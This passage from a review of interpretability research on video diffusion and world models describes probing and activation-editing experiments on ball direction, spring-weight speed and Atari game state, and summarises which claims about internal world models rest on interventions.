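| Ball still clearly rolls left after the opposite push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The opposite push is a control. If any disturbance could send the ball to the right, some balls would have rolled that way after this push too, but none did. The edited direction therefore has a causal effect on which way the ball rolls.

The last row shows that the edits also damage the clips. A ball rolling left should keep rolling left after a leftward push, but two-thirds of the Open-Sora clips no longer showed clear leftward motion. The ball-tracking program could not classify these clips, for example because the ball moved vertically or the picture degenerated.

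Kneifl and colleagues could not change speed or gravity in this way. Their probes read both quantities well from activations averaged over several positions, but shifting the activations at every position by the same amount damaged the video before it changed the motion. For gravity, the only evidence is that a probe can read it from the activations.

### Restoring a motion that the model did not use

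*A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the Othello experiment, because the researchers calculated an edit from physical quantities and checked the motion it produced. They trained a 488-million-parameter video model on videos of coloured weights swinging back and forth on a spring. Red weights always moved slowly and blue ones quickly. The researchers then showed the model a red weight moving quickly, a combination absent from its training.

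The model often slowed the weight down, as if its colour determined its speed. Kang and colleagues' models similarly kept a ball's colour but changed its speed. In both cases, the clip alone cannot show whether the network failed to extract the speed or extracted it but relied on the colour instead.

To find out, Wang and colleagues ran the model twice with the same motion and the same starting noise, once with a blue weight and once with a red one. They added the difference between the two sets of activations to the red run. The recovery score compares the resulting frequencies:

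`R = (ω_edited − ω_red) / (ω_blue − ω_red)`

If the red weight swings at 2.6 radians per second, the blue one at 5.8 and the edited one at 5.6, the edit has a recovery of 3.0/3.2, or 0.94. In three separately trained models, 92.4% of the edits had a recovery between 0.75 and 1.25.

Copying activations from a correct run could simply copy the answer. The researchers therefore looked for a pattern in the edits and found that four numbers were enough to describe most of their effect. They fitted a formula for each of these numbers:

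`z = β_0 + β_c cos θ + β_s sin θ`

The angle θ represents the weight's position and velocity in the last observed frame, and the β values are constants, with one set for fast motion and one for slow. The researchers could calculate the edit for a new video from the weight's position, its velocity and the desired type of motion, without a second run. Recovery was between 0.75 and 1.25 for 85.9% of these edits.

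The experiment also worked in a pretrained version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on the spring videos, with a median recovery of 0.95 for fast motion and 0.92 for slow motion. In a separate experiment with falling objects, edits calculated from a chosen strength of gravity had a median recovery of 0.97.

These networks had therefore learned to continue the fast motion but did not always do so. However, their representation still ties speed to colour. When the edit made a red weight swing quickly, it also shifted the weight's colour towards blue, the colour of every fast weight in training.

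The edits stopped working abruptly at a certain depth in the network. In one version of Wan, an edit after block 12 could still restore the motion, but the same edit after block 13 typically could not. In the smaller spring models, the signal for the correct motion remained measurable after this point, so a probe there would detect a motion that no longer determined the video.

The researchers traced the lost influence to attention, through which the new frames receive information from the observed ones. In one model, they strengthened the motion signal in a single attention component. At the best strength, 56.3% of 48 failed clips followed the observed motion. At twice that strength, most clips showed motion that was neither properly slow nor properly fast.

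Training order also affected the results. When Wan was trained on the biased red and blue videos from the start, it followed the observed motion in only 9.4% of the conflicting cases. Training it first on grey weights, whose colour did not indicate their speed, raised the share to 80.5%. As with NeuralOS's close-button shortcut, examples that separated a cue from the real cause made the model more likely to use the cause.

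The studies disagree about when motion can be changed during denoising. Kneifl and colleagues changed a ball's direction with edits in the first quarter of the steps, and *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) places most motion planning in the first five of 50 steps. In the spring model, edits limited to the early steps did not restore the motion. The tasks differ, since the spring model continues an observed motion, while the other generators must produce a new one.

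### Interactive models and the location of their memory

The Othello method is harder to apply to playable worlds because the state changes with every action. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two models that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS is a transformer, and DIAMOND is the diffusion design that Rivard and colleagues compared with NeuralOS.

In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while probes on the raw pixels failed completely. Probes could recover the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both models, but also from the raw pixels, so those results provide little information about the networks.

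Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions found by the probes. Stronger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because strengthening almost any push could increase its effect. In a convincing test, shifting the ball's encoded position to the left would make the predicted ball appear on the left, and random pushes of the same size would not. Zhang reports no intervention on DIAMOND.

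A model can keep such a state in a compressed memory, as NeuralOS does, or in a window of earlier frames. In their survey of state and dynamics, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that ran the spring experiments, write the first option as an update of the state S from its previous value, the new observation O and the last action A:

`S_t = Enc(S_(t−1), O_t, A_(t−1))`

A model with a window instead uses the last k observations as its state, and some use the entire history:

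`S_t ≈ O_(t−k), …, O_t` or `S_t = O_1, …, O_t`

Suppose a circle in the toy arena spends 30 frames behind a panel. A compressed memory could store its position and velocity in four numbers, however long the circle stays hidden. But if the network discards one of them, it cannot recover that number from the frames. A model with a 16-frame window has no record of the circle by the time it should emerge. A model that keeps the full history still has the information, but it has to retrieve it from more and more frames.

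Where a model keeps its state also affects what researchers can test. In NeuralOS, they could edit the RNN's memory once and check whether a folder that the user never created appears many frames later. In a model that rebuilds its state from earlier frames, the same edit might disappear at the next step unless it had already changed the picture. Researchers would have to repeat the edit or change the stored history.

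### Which claims rest on interventions

The evidence for an internal world model is strongest for small, open models of simple motion and weakest for the systems that generate the most varied new content.

| Model | What researchers read inside it | What they changed inside it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring models and Wan 1.3B (Wang and colleagues) | Motion signal organised by position and velocity | The same signal | Usually restored the correct frequency |
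| Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 (Kneifl and colleagues) | Speed, direction, gravity and others | Direction only | Reversed the ball in 31 to 45% of cases |
| IRIS (Zhang) | Positions and score | Positions | Changed predictions, but not shown to be the right change |
| Wan 1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX (*The Invisible Hand of Physics*) | Plausibility, position and velocity | Whole blocks, by adding noise | Reduced plausibility |
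| DIAMOND (Zhang) | Positions and score | Nothing | None |
| Lamp models (Li and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence from outputs only |
| NeuralOS (Rivard and colleagues) | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence from outputs only |

The published evidence about Genie, Solaris, Veo and Sora also consists of outputs. Their developers could probe the models' activations, but outsiders have no access to them. Claims that these systems understand physics or contain a model of the world therefore have no support from interventions inside the networks.

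The successful edits also did not involve hidden state, which matters most for long sessions. They changed things like a ball's direction or a weight's speed, which are visible in the frames around the edit, unlike the contents of a closed folder or a street behind the camera. None of these studies changed such a hidden fact inside a video generator and then checked whether the change appeared when the user opened the folder or turned around.
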